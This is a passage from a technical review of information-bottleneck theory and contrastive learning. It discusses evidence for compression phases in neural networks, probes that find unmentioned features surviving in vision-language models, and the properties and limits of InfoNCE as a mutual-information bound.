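Saxe and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with other units. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, recount the outcome: networks with tanh units showed a compression phase, while networks with ReLU units did not, and the ReLU networks still generalised well. (A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is far more common in modern networks than tanh.)

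The binning explains the difference. As training proceeds, the weights grow and tanh units saturate, meaning their outputs pile up near −1 and 1. In the layer with two units, 30 bins per unit make 900 cells, enough to record up to 9.8 bits. If both units saturate, nearly all the outputs fall into the four corner cells, and the measured information cannot exceed about 2 bits. ReLU units don't saturate in this way because their outputs have no upper limit.

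However, the network may not have lost any information. Tanh is strictly increasing, so two different inputs almost never give exactly the same outputs, and someone who could read the outputs precisely could still tell all 4,096 patterns apart. I(X;Z) is then 12 bits before, during and after training. Goldfeld and colleagues (2019) made the general objection that in a network without noise, the true I(X;Z) cannot fall because it is either constant or, for continuous inputs, infinite. The binned estimate tracks how tightly the outputs cluster. Clustering is a meaningful change because it brings inputs with the same label together, but a later layer with fine enough resolution could still separate outputs that fall in the same bin.

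Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed how Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information, and other researchers continued to find compression. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both a fitting phase and a compression phase. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, describe two more studies. In one, Gabrié and colleagues (2019) found that compression can occur even with ReLU units if the input mixes relevant and irrelevant information. The other, a 2023 analysis of a much larger image classifier, VGG16, also found both phases, but its estimates violated the data processing inequality at one layer, so at least some of them were wrong. Spiridonov and colleagues also cite a review of the literature, which concluded that the results depend heavily on the choice of estimator.

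The activation function therefore doesn't determine whether a network appears to compress. But the original claim required actual compression, and I think the objection stands, because a fall in a binned estimate of mutual information is no evidence that a network has lost the ability to distinguish two inputs.

### Other kinds of compression

Westphal and colleagues kept the idea of two phases but changed how compression is measured. They start from synergy, the information that features provide only in combination, as in the earlier example of two coin tosses and a record of whether they match. Their compression term measures how much each input feature reveals about the network's correct outputs on its own, and how much all the other features reveal without it. The term falls as the outputs come to depend on features jointly.

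With this term, networks showed a compression phase for all five activation functions tested, whereas with the standard term only tanh networks did. The contrast was similar in image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers. The new term also avoids infinite values in most cases. But it describes how a network combines its inputs into an output, so it can fall while a hidden layer still holds any amount of unused information. The result may therefore help explain generalisation, but it leaves open whether an irrelevant feature survives.

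Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) fixed a different weakness, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains. The classical theory assumes the encoder is fixed in advance, but a real encoder is learned from the training data. It could memorise the label of every training example and output that label. This code stores very little about each input, so it looks ideally compressed, yet the encoder may be useless on new inputs. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore added a second term, the information the encoder carries about its training set, and proved the first rigorous generalisation guarantee based on the bottleneck.

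They also tested the correction on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, measuring the generalisation gap as the difference between a network's loss on training data and on new data. Representation information given the label, taken at the layer where it was smallest, had a correlation of 0.71 with this gap. Adding the encoder term raised the correlation to 0.84.

Yang and colleagues found a higher correlation without estimating mutual information. They gave a network the training data in 40 blocks of increasing size and measured its loss on each block after training it only on the earlier ones. They then added up these losses and subtracted the finished network's loss on the same data. The difference, called the prequential regret, is large when a network needs a lot of data before it predicts well. Under a condition that holds for typical networks that fit their training data closely,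 the expected regret is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights. Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret's correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.92 for both loss and classification error.

This is good evidence that a kind of compression accompanies generalisation, but the regret concerns compression of the weights, which doesn't determine what information the network discards. For example, an encoder that copies its input has a very short description and discards nothing. A network that is simple in this sense can therefore keep every safety-relevant feature or none of them.

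Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct from that layer's output. They passed small patches of the input to each convolutional layer in nine ImageNet classifiers through that layer, fitted a decoder to recover the patches, and calculated the fraction of the patches' variance it recovered. Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, this fraction fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the nine networks.

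Layers with random weights, given the same inputs, lost about as much information as the trained layers. Averaged over layers, the difference that training made ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 across 13 models (the nine plus four trained on smaller images). It was negative in 10 of them, so training usually discarded slightly more than random weights did. The number of independent directions in which a layer's inputs varied, compared with its number of outputs, predicted the loss better than training did. The score uses a linear decoder, which misses information that isn't encoded linearly, and it covers one layer at a time, not the path from the photograph to the final layer. Even so, the results suggest that much of the loss in these networks comes from their architecture and would occur whatever the target was.

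### Language models during pretraining

Language models are far too large for the binning method, so Conklin and colleagues used an estimator that needs less computation in *Learning is Forgetting*. It takes the model's internal state for each token (a word or piece of a word), scales it to length one, and compares it with 100 randomly chosen directions. It then divides each state into shares among the directions, with larger shares for closer directions. Averaging these shares over many tokens gives a distribution whose entropy measures how widely the states are spread. To estimate how much information the states carry about the input, the estimator subtracts the average entropy among states that share the same input. The result is averaged over layers and given on a scale from 0 to 1.

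"The same input" also has to be defined, because a model's input is all the text so far, and most long passages occur only once, which leaves nothing to average over. Conklin and colleagues grouped states by the current token alone, or by the last two, three or four tokens. They also grouped states by the text that follows, using the same number of tokens for input and target. Most of their estimates came from 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.

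They applied this to saved copies of OLMo2, an open family of language models, from successive stages of pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter version followed the two-phase pattern. Its information about the following text rose first, and then, as its prediction loss began to level off, its information about the input fell and it moved towards the theoretical bound. The 32-billion-parameter version did much the same. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. A 1.7-billion-parameter model from another family also did not approach the bound.

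Conklin and colleagues conclude that models below 7 billion parameters struggle to compress. The older Pythia models don't fit this pattern well, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding at the end of training. This may be because Pythia models were trained on only about 7% as much text as OLMo2. If so, the threshold depends on the amount of data as well as on model size.

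Conklin and colleagues used the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) as a simplified bound because computing the true bottleneck curve for language is infeasible. No representation can cross this line because of the data processing inequality. They measured how close a model comes to it by the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z), which equals 1 on the line. As with the digit labels, the true curve follows the line only when the input determines the target. The continuation of a text is never certain, so the true curve lies lower, and a model can fall short of the line without wasting any capacity.

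The ratio can also be higher for a code that discards predictive information. In the earlier example with noisy topic and hazard tags, a code that keeps only the topic has a ratio of 0.53, while one that also keeps the hazard stores twice as much and has a ratio of 0.33. By this measure the first code is better compressed, even though it predicts less.

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.52 with average performance. They also gave the models prompts with two possible continuations, one of which human raters had preferred, and measured how much information the internal states contained about which one was preferred. This preference information correlated more strongly with performance, at 0.76.

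Preference information is the closest analogue of I(Z;S) in this debate, because it concerns a particular feature that people care about. The preference data often favour the more correct or more relevant answer, so a model that knows more will tend to separate the two continuations better. The correlation between preference information and benchmark scores therefore doesn't show that training a model to represent preferences would raise its scores, or that a high-scoring model acts on preferences. The instruction-following test offers a partial check. Preference information predicted scores on it, though only modestly (0.39), while the compression ratio did not (0.07).

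### What three models keep while answering a question

If language models approach an optimal compression of their input, irrelevant details might disappear. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested this at Apple with three models that take images as well as text. They asked each model whether an image contained a certain object, such as a bicycle, and told it to answer in one word. They then trained probes to detect properties the question didn't mention, such as whether a person was present.

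They ran the probes on three progressively narrower kinds of representation. The widest was the model's internal state at its best layer. The second was projections from the tuned lens, a method that translates the state at each layer into a provisional guess at the answer. The narrowest was a set of between two and several hundred logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes at detecting an unmentioned person, where guessing scores 0.50.

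| Representation | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state, best layer | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Tuned-lens projections for the top two tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Top two logits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Logits equal to twice the number of layers | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Logits equal to 10 or 13 times the number of layers | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The top two logits, essentially the scores for "yes" and "no", behave like a bottleneck. A linear probe recovers nothing about the person from them, though it recovers some information about noise added to the image, which often changes the models' answers. The irrelevant detail survives everywhere else, and several hundred of the final logits reveal it almost as well as the full internal state does. The low figures for the tuned lens are partly due to the probe, since a small convolutional network reached 0.90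 or more on the same projections in all three models.

Computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks gave similar results. Probes on the internal states estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.60 to 0.73, compared with 2.00 for the baseline and 1.78 for the top two logits. Probes also recovered attributes of the object being asked about whether or not the question mentioned them, but did better on the mentioned ones. So the models prioritise the information needed to answer the question but don't remove the rest.

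Transformers retain irrelevant information partly because each layer adds its output to the state it received, so earlier information carries forward unless a later layer cancels it. This retention is a privacy risk. Some commercial services reveal the top 20 logits for each answer, and probes given only those logits detected the person with an accuracy of up to 0.62.

### How both findings can hold

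The two studies measured different things, which is why they appear to contradict each other. Conklin and colleagues' estimator is coarse. A distribution over 100 directions has at most 6.6 bits of entropy, and the highest score any open model reached for information about the current token was 0.15, or about 1 bit. Identifying one token out of 50,000 can take up to 15.6 bits, and a Transformer's internal states almost surely identify the whole prompt. The falling curve therefore reflects a change in the broad arrangement of the states, much as binned tanh outputs reflected clustering. A probe measures one property along whichever direction reveals it best. A property that shifts a state slightly along one of several thousand directions can be easy to read with a probe and still barely change the estimate.

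Rare features widen this gap. A hazard that appears in one of every thousand samples carries about 0.011 bits of information, and a model could keep or lose all of it without visibly changing an average over 10,000 samples of web text. A curve that approaches the bound is therefore not evidence for or against the model having kept a particular S.

The studies also used different targets. Fedzechkina and colleagues used the answer to one question, to which a person beside the bicycle was irrelevant, while Conklin and colleagues used whatever text comes next. An internal state that holds information about the person is wasteful if the target is that answer, but may be efficient if the target is the text that follows, since the user's next message could well be about the person.

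### The target of a general-purpose model

Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that the bottleneck defines an optimal representation only relative to a specific target, while a general-purpose model has to support many tasks not listed in advance. They leave open what such a model's target is. Conklin and colleagues take the target of each internal state to be all the text that follows, because the next token alone is too narrow. Pretraining scores the model on predicting the next token, but later positions in a text draw on the states at earlier ones, so errors in predicting a distant word also adjust those earlier states.

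When the target is all the text that follows, few features of the input are nuisances, because a nuisance must make no difference to any later text. The hazard in a request does affect later text, since people refuse, warn or ask what is going on, so keeping it at least helps a model predict their replies. When the only target was the topic, the optimal code dropped the hazard at every β.

Whether ordinary training discards irrelevant information depends on how strongly it penalizes each stored bit, but its loss has no β to set that penalty. Limited width, noise in training and competition between features penalize storage to some degree, but nobody can measure that penalty and compare it with a threshold such as 6.25. The internal states in the Apple study suggest that the penalty is low for common visual properties. The study did not test rare or subtle properties, which are less useful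 for prediction and more likely to be discarded.

The target also changes after pretraining, when developers train the model on human preferences. Conklin and colleagues found that Llama models held more preference information after this stage, while the total information they held about their input changed little. The newest Gemma models showed the same increase, but earlier ones had no consistent pattern. This suggests that later training mostly modifies a representation that pretraining built for a broad target. A model trained from scratch to predict one narrow label doesn't start with such a representation.

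## How contrastive learning raises a bound on mutual information

The information bottleneck needs a target that someone has to supply. Contrastive learning replaces that target with a second view of the same item, so it can train an encoder without labels. It developed from an older objective that trains the encoder to keep as much information about its input as possible.

### From one input to two views

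In 1988 Ralph Linsker proposed the InfoMax principle of choosing the encoder that maximises I(X;Z), the quantity that the information bottleneck penalises. Without constraints, a copy of the input reaches the maximum, and so does any invertible scrambling of it, even if the result is useless to a later stage. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) note in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that Linsker's paper already discussed constraints, such as a limit on what the encoder can compute or noise in its output.

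What the encoder keeps then depends on the constraint. If the code is a single binary digit, for example, an InfoMax encoder keeps the topic bit A, which carries one bit of information, rather than a one-in-a-thousand hazard, which carries 0.011 bits.

Becker and Hinton (1992) compared two codes with each other rather than one code with the input. Their network learned to find surfaces in random-dot stereograms, which are pairs of random-dot images in which only the shift between left and right reveals depth. Two neighbouring patches have no dots in common, but if a smooth surface runs through both, their depths are similar. One patch's code can therefore predict the other's only by representing depth.

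In general, let V₁ and V₂ be two views of an item X, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be their codes. The objective is to maximise I(Z₁;Z₂). Tschannen and colleagues show that this quantity is a lower bound on the InfoMax objective, using the data processing inequality twice. The two codes are related only through the item they come from, so they form a chain Z₁ → X → Z₂, and therefore I(Z₁;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁). Adding the second code cannot reduce the information about X, so I(X;Z₁) ≤ I(X;Z₁,Z₂). Together these give

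I(Z₁;Z₂) ≤ I(X;Z₁,Z₂).

If the two codes share five bits, they jointly hold at least five bits about the item. The same inequality implies that the codes cannot share more information than the views do (I(Z₁;Z₂) ≤ I(V₁;V₂)). This limit is usually finite even for continuous data, where the plain InfoMax objective can be infinite.

A detail that appears in only one view adds nothing to I(Z₁;Z₂), so the objective doesn't reward keeping it. The objective doesn't penalize keeping it either, since exact copies of both views also reach the maximum. The designer's choice of views therefore determines which details the objective rewards.

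### One training step

Computing I(Z₁;Z₂) directly would require the probability distribution of the codes, and training has only samples. Contrastive methods use a matching test instead. If a classifier can tell true pairs of codes from mismatched ones, the codes must share information. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced the standard version, InfoNCE, in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. One training step goes as follows:

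1. Draw a batch of K items at random from the training data.
2. Make two views of each item, such as two random crops of a photograph.
3. Encode all the views. Call the two codes of item i uᵢ and wᵢ.
4. Use the critic, a scoring function f, to score every combination of a first code with a second code. This fills a K × K table, with the K positive pairs on the diagonal and the negative pairs everywhere else.
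5. Apply a softmax to each row, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, so that they become probabilities. The row's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true partner.
6. Average the loss over the rows, adjust the encoder and the critic to reduce it, and start again with a new batch.

As a formula, the loss is

L = −(1/K) Σᵢ log [ exp f(uᵢ,wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(uᵢ,wⱼ) ].

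The critic is often simply the cosine similarity of the two codes, which lies between −1 and 1, divided by a constant called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a similarity of 0.3 gives a score of 3. Other critics multiply the codes through a learned matrix or feed both into a small network.

Suppose the true partner in a batch of four scores 3 and the other three candidates score 0. Exponentiating gives 20.09 for the partner and 1 for each of the others, so the partner's probability is 20.09/23.09 = 0.870 and the loss is −ln 0.870 = 0.139 nats. If every row has these scores, log K − L is 1.386 − 0.139 = 1.247 nats, or about 1.8 bits. The table repeats the calculation, in nats, for other partner scores, with the wrong candidates always at 0.

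| Score of the true partner | Its probability | Loss | log 4 − loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.386 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.744 | 0.643 |
| 3 | 0.870 | 0.139 | 1.247 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.379 |

The probabilities also set the size of the update. At a score of 3, a small increase in the partner's score lowers the loss by 0.130 times the increase, because 0.130 is the total probability on the wrong candidates. The same increase in one wrong candidate's score raises the loss by 0.043 times the increase. Training therefore pulls the codes of true partners together and pushes other codes apart. The pull weakens as the guesses improve, falling to 0.007 at a score of 6.

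### Why the loss gives a bound

The last column of the table matters because, averaged over batches,

I(Z₁;Z₂) ≥ log K − L.

Van den Oord and colleagues derived the bound approximately, replacing a sum over the wrong candidates with its expected value. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) gave the first full proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, starting from an older lower bound and letting its critic depend on the whole batch. A shorter argument treats each row as a guessing game.

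The player holds a code u and sees a list of K candidate codes. The partner of u is at a random position J, and the other K − 1 candidates come from unrelated items. Before looking at the list, the player's uncertainty about J is log K. The softmax is a guess about J, and L is the average cross-entropy of that guess. As with the decoder in the variational bottleneck, this cross-entropy cannot be lower than the uncertainty that really remains, H(J|list,u). Therefore

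log K − L ≤ I(J; list | u).

Now compare the list with a decoy list, in which all K candidates come from unrelated items. For someone who knows J, the real list differs from a decoy in only one place, where a partner of u replaces a random code. The KL divergence between the two lists, averaged over u, is therefore the divergence between a partner's distribution and a random code's distribution, which is exactly I(Z₁;Z₂). This divergence splits into the information the list gives about J and the difference that remains for someone who doesn't know J:

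I(Z₁;Z₂) = I(J; list | u) + KL[real list ‖ decoy list].

The last term cannot be negative, so I(J; list | u) is at most I(Z₁;Z₂), which completes the proof.

Lowering the loss raises the guaranteed minimum, but the mutual information itself may stay the same. The critic may only have become better at using information the codes already shared.

The proof also assumes that the wrong candidates are independent of the true pair. Tschannen and colleagues dropped this assumption in a test on pairs of numbers whose true mutual information was 0.02 nats. They drew all the pairs in a batch around the same random point. The two numbers in a pair had a correlation of 0.9 around that point, but 0.2 over the whole data set. InfoNCE then exceeded the true mutual information, so it was no longer a lower bound.

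Practitioners often break this assumption on purpose. In van den Oord and colleagues' work on speech, drawing negatives from the same speaker worked better than mixing speakers. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) extends the bound to cover negatives drawn from a restricted set of difficult cases.

### The log K ceiling and the limits of estimation

The loss L is never negative, so the bound log K − L cannot exceed log K. For a batch of four the maximum is 1.386 nats, or 2 bits, and the example with a score of 3 reached 90% of it. The maximum is 6 bits for a batch of 64 and 12 bits for a batch of 4,096. If two views of a photograph shared 100 bits, InfoNCE would need a batch of about 10³⁰ photographs for the bound to reach that value. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger*, call this limit the log-K curse and link it to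 the failure of contrastive training with small batches.

A better estimator cannot raise the limit by much if its bound must be reliable for every distribution. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018), McAllester and Stratos considered any procedure that takes N sampled pairs and returns a lower bound on their mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the pairs came from. They proved that, for N of at least 50, the returned bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of cases. With a million pairs, this is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 200 bits would take about 10²⁹ pairs.

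The reason is that a sample doesn't show how much variety it has missed. Suppose someone draws 1,000 photographs and all of them differ. The supply might be endless, but 1,000 draws from only 50 million equally likely photographs would also all differ about 99% of the time. The entropy of that smaller supply is ln 50,000,000 = 17.7 nats, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. Since the samples usually look alike in both cases, a procedure that must be correct in both has to report a figure low enough for the smaller supply. McAllester and Stratos's formula limits that figure to 18.8 nats for N = 1,000.

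McAllester and Stratos also proved a version for the KL divergence between two distributions. Even if the procedure knows the first distribution exactly and has to sample only the second, it cannot guarantee that the divergence is more than ln N. These results contradict an earlier theorem from the paper that introduced the MINE estimator. According to that theorem, a manageable number of samples is enough for accurate estimates, but they found an error in its proof.

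McAllester and Stratos's theorem limits what a procedure can guarantee, but an estimate without a guarantee can still be close to the truth. They suggest estimating H(Z₁) and H(Z₁|Z₂) separately and subtracting. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it can reach large values. If the encoder adds noise of a known form, as in the variational bottleneck, Poole and colleagues show how to bound I(X;Z) from above and below without training a critic, although the lower bound still cannot exceed log K.

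The limit is also much less of a problem for a single safety-relevant feature. A yes-or-no hazard S has at most one bit of entropy, so I(Z;S) is far below the range where the theorem matters. Certifying that a code contains S takes labelled examples. If the hazard is rare, collecting enough of them takes many samples, but not an astronomical number.

### The divergence that InfoNCE bounds

InfoNCE can be inaccurate even when log K is larger than the true mutual information. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the highest value any critic can reach is the K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence, rather than the mutual information. The list has a different distribution for each of the K positions the partner could occupy, and the K-way divergence is the average KL divergence of these distributions from their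 mixture. In the guessing game, this is I(J; list | u).

The shortfall is therefore the other term in the proof, KL[real list ‖ decoy list]. This term is positive whenever the codes share any information, so InfoNCE's value is below the true mutual information for every finite K. The shortfall shrinks as K grows, because a single partner is harder to detect in a longer list of unrelated codes.

Suppose the topic and hazard bits, A and S, are independent and fair, and both views reveal them perfectly, so the views share 2 bits. In a batch of four, each wrong candidate has a one in four chance of matching the true partner on both bits, in which case no critic can tell them apart. If N wrong candidates match, the best possible guess gives the partner a probability of 1/(1 + N), for a loss of log₂(1 + N) bits. This loss averages 0.68 bits, which leaves a value of 1.32 bits, although the ceiling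 and the true mutual information are both 2. The table gives the best possible values, in bits, for encoders that keep both bits or only the topic.

| Batch size K | Ceiling, log₂ K | Encoder keeps A and S | Encoder keeps A only | Gain from keeping S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 6 | 1.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

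Keeping the hazard bit always adds one bit to the mutual information, but with a batch of two it raises the bound by only a quarter of a bit. In small batches the topic alone often identifies the partner, so the hazard bit adds less.

Ryu and colleagues also give a formula for an upper limit on InfoNCE's value. For a true mutual information of 2 bits, the formula gives 1.19 bits at K = 4 and 1.93 at K = 64. The table's values of 1.32 and 1.97 exceed these limits, so the formula cannot be correct. The proof reverses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. The result about the K-way divergence does not depend on this step.

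Another weakness of InfoNCE as a way to measure mutual information is that its critic learns the right scores only up to an unknown constant for each u. The best critic learns the logarithm of p(w|u)/p(w), which compares how common w is as a partner of u with how common it is overall, but adding the same number to all the scores for one u leaves the softmax unchanged. Ryu and colleagues remove the ambiguity by sometimes presenting a list that doesn't contain u's partner and adding "none of these" as an answer. They can then estimate the mutual information by averaging the learned scores over true pairs instead of using the loss, and the log K ceiling no longer applies.

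They tested the method with batches of 64 on artificial Gaussian data, digit images and numerical codes of film reviews, where the true mutual information ranged from 2 to 10 bits. Its estimates were closer to the true values than those of existing estimators. It was also the best at predicting which proteins interact, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.97 for two classes of pairs, against 0.77 and 0.95 for the next best method. But the better estimates did not lead to better representations.

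The mutual-information reading of InfoNCE still holds, even though InfoNCE also bounds a different divergence. This K-way divergence never exceeds the mutual information, so raising it also raises a guaranteed minimum for the mutual information. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025) derived a tight guarantee of this kind for the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence, which underlies methods in which a classifier judges whether a single pair is true or mismatched.

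### Predictive coding, SimCLR and image–text training

Contrastive methods differ mainly in where the two views come from. In van den Oord and colleagues' contrastive predictive coding, the first view is the past of a sequence and the second is a piece of its future. For speech, an encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a code, and a second network summarises the codes so far into a context. The critic uses this context to pick from a set of candidates the code that occurs a given number of steps later. The same method works on images if the encoder reads patches in a fixed order and the critic picks a later patch.

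SimCLR, a method for photographs, makes both views by randomly altering one picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and encodes them with the same network. CLIP uses an image and its caption as the two views. Because these are different kinds of data, it trains a separate encoder for each, and the critic compares their codes by cosine similarity. The wrong answers for each image are the other captions in the batch, and those for each caption are the other images. Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026), in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution*, name SimCLR and CLIP as examples of what they call a dominant paradigm for representation learning.

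## Why more mutual information does not mean a better representation

Encoders trained with InfoNCE often do well on tasks they weren't trained for. InfoNCE raises a lower bound on mutual information, so Tschannen and colleagues tested whether the encoders succeed because their codes share more information. They found that the amount of mutual information is a poor guide to how useful a representation is.

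### Experiments on half a digit

Tschannen and colleagues used the top and bottom halves of each MNIST digit, 392 pixels each, as the two views. They trained one encoder per half to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information between the codes, using either InfoNCE or NWJ, an older bound without the log K ceiling. Unless stated otherwise, the critic was bilinear, meaning that it multiplies the two codes through a learned matrix. After training, they froze the top half's encoder and trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the encoder's code. A linear classifier on the top half's raw pixels is about 85% accurate, and ordinary networks trained with labels reach about 94%.

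In the first experiment, the encoders were invertible whatever their weights, so the codes always shared exactly as much information as the two halves did. This was the maximum possible, so the exact mutual information would have provided no training signal. Yet both bounds rose during training, and so did the classifier's accuracy. This is probably because a bilinear critic can use only some kinds of relationship between codes, so the encoders rearranged the information into a form it could use. That form also suited a linear classifier.

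An invertible encoder can also make the information harder to use. Tschannen and colleagues trained the same architecture against a linear classifier. The classifier learned to identify the digit, while the encoder learned to push the classifier's predicted probabilities towards 10% for every digit. The encoder began as nearly a copy of the pixels, with accuracy at the 85% baseline. By the end, a newly trained linear classifier did worse on the encoder's codes than on raw pixels, even though the mutual information was still at its maximum.

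They also offer a thought experiment about PNG files, which are compressed losslessly and so contain everything in the image. A linear classifier given the file's raw bits would probably do worse than one given the pixels, because the meaning of each bit depends on the bits before it. If the image contained a hazard S, I(Z;S) would be as high as possible, but a linear monitor might still miss the hazard.

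In another experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that could be invertible but didn't have to be, and added the same random noise to both halves of each image. Because the halves shared this noise, an encoder that removed it would lower the mutual information. The encoders started close to a plain copy, which keeps everything. Training made them steadily harder to invert, apparently because they shrank part of the noise, and accuracy rose at the same time. Shrinking a signal loses no information in principle, but a later stage may be unable to recover it.

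In the next experiment, which compared critics, the bilinear critic had the lowest NWJ value but trained the encoders with the best accuracy. A more flexible critic, a small neural network that took both codes as input, gave a higher NWJ value, but its encoders barely beat the raw pixels. On the mutual-information view, the flexible critic should train a better encoder because it can give a tighter bound. But it can also match codes in which the information is tangled, so training puts less pressure on the encoder to untangle it.

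Finally, Tschannen and colleagues trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one of similar size (220,000 and 238,000 parameters) to reach the same value of the bound, first 2 nats and then 4. The convolutional codes were clearly better for classification with either bound. Both architectures reach about 94% accuracy when trained with labels, so the fully connected network was capable of learning the task.

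The images are small, and a linear classifier can use only the information that is linearly accessible in a representation, so the differences in accuracy might be smaller with a more flexible classifier. Even so, the invertible encoders have identical mutual information and very different accuracy, which shows that mutual information alone does not determine how good a representation is.

### A better estimator with no better representations

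InfoNCE measures mutual information poorly, so a more accurate objective might train better encoders. Ryu and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with their corrected version of InfoNCE, which adds "none of these" to the possible answers. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with each of five objectives, keeping the optimiser and the batch size of 256 the same. They then used a linear probe to predict each image's class. The table gives the percentage of images for which the correct class was the probe's top prediction, and the percentage for which it was among the top five.

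| Training objective | First guess | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 65.98 | 89.69 |
| InfoNCE with "none of these" | 65.74 | 89.24 |
| χ² | 65.59 | 88.40 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 61.69 | 87.33 |
| Spherical score | 4.33 | 17.91 |

The correction showed no sign of a benefit, though the gap of 0.24 points is too small to show that it did harm. The last four objectives in the table all have the same ideal critic in theory, which gives the exact ratio between how often two codes occur as a pair and how often they would occur together by chance. Their accuracies nevertheless range from 4% to 66%. Ryu and colleagues attribute the low Jensen–Shannon result to evaluating one pair at a time instead of a long list, and the collapse of the spherical score to difficulties in optimisation.

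Some researchers still find mutual information a helpful framework. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* used it to unify several methods and design new objectives that improved classification, object detection and segmentation. But it found that the choice of views and negatives was critical, which fits the claim that the size of the bound isn't what matters. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) proved that contrastive training on two kinds of data, such as images and text, does maximise mutual information if it also tunes the temperature, and that the resulting codes adapt to the number of dimensions the data really have. This adaptation is part of what makes the codes useful, since a compressed file would also maximise mutual information. *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) extends the framework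 to losses that match coordinates of the code across a batch instead of items.

### Learning a density ratio

Ryu and colleagues suggest that contrastive learning works because it factorises the density ratio p(u,w)/(p(u)p(w)), which describes how every possible first view relates to every possible second view. The logarithm of this ratio is called pointwise mutual information. Mutual information is the average of that logarithm over true pairs, so it reduces the whole relationship to one number.

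The log ratios form a huge table, with a row for each first view and a column for each second view. If the critic is an inner product, which multiplies the two codes coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, the encoders have to reproduce this table using a short list of numbers for each view. Views that relate to the rest of the data in similar ways then get similar codes.

The topic and hazard bits show what this account predicts. Suppose the first view reveals both bits, while the second gets the topic wrong one time in ten and the hazard wrong three times in ten. True pairs then agree on the topic 90% of the time, against 50% by chance, a ratio of 1.8. They disagree 10% of the time, a ratio of 0.2. For the hazard the ratios are 1.4 and 0.6. The two bits are independent, so the ratios multiply and their logarithms add. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, with a and s for the first view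 and a′ and s′ for the second, the log ratio in nats is

1.10 aa′ + 0.42 ss′ + a constant.

An inner product can reproduce the ratio exactly with two coordinates, one for the topic and one for the hazard. If there is room for only one coordinate, the topic is the better choice because it contributes more to the ratio. A code that stored the topic and whether the topic and hazard differ would contain just as much information, but no inner product with it could produce the hazard term ss′. So this account predicts that encoders keep the shared features that explain most of the ratio, in a form an inner product can use.

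Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues analyse CLIP's loss in the same way in *Understanding multimodal contrastive learning through pointwise mutual information*. Real data may not fit an inner product as neatly as two independent bits do. Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues found in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (2026) that bilinear and similar critics systematically overestimate how many dimensions a prediction task needs. The account also can't explain why objectives with the same ideal ratio gave such different accuracies in Ryu and colleagues' own test.

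### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, explain the same loss through geometry. Contrastive methods usually scale every code to length one, which places it on the surface of a sphere. Alignment means that the two views of an item have nearby codes, and uniformity means that the codes of all items spread evenly over the sphere. Wang and Isola measure the two properties as follows, with lower values better:

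alignment loss = average of ‖z₁ − z₂‖² over positive pairs

uniformity loss = log of the average of exp(−2‖z − z′‖²) over independent pairs.

Wang and Isola (2020) proved that as the number of negatives grows, the InfoNCE loss (minus a constant that depends only on that number) approaches the sum of two terms. Perfect alignment minimises the first, and perfect uniformity, where it is possible, minimises the second.

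Alignment is a stronger requirement than high mutual information. If the second encoder reversed the sign of every coordinate, each code would still predict its partner perfectly, but the two would be on opposite sides of the sphere. Tschannen and colleagues had proposed a related explanation. With one shared encoder and an inner-product critic, InfoNCE matches a known loss from metric learning, which trains encoders to put similar items close together. On that view, a simple critic is a sensible measure of similarity rather than a poor estimator of mutual information.

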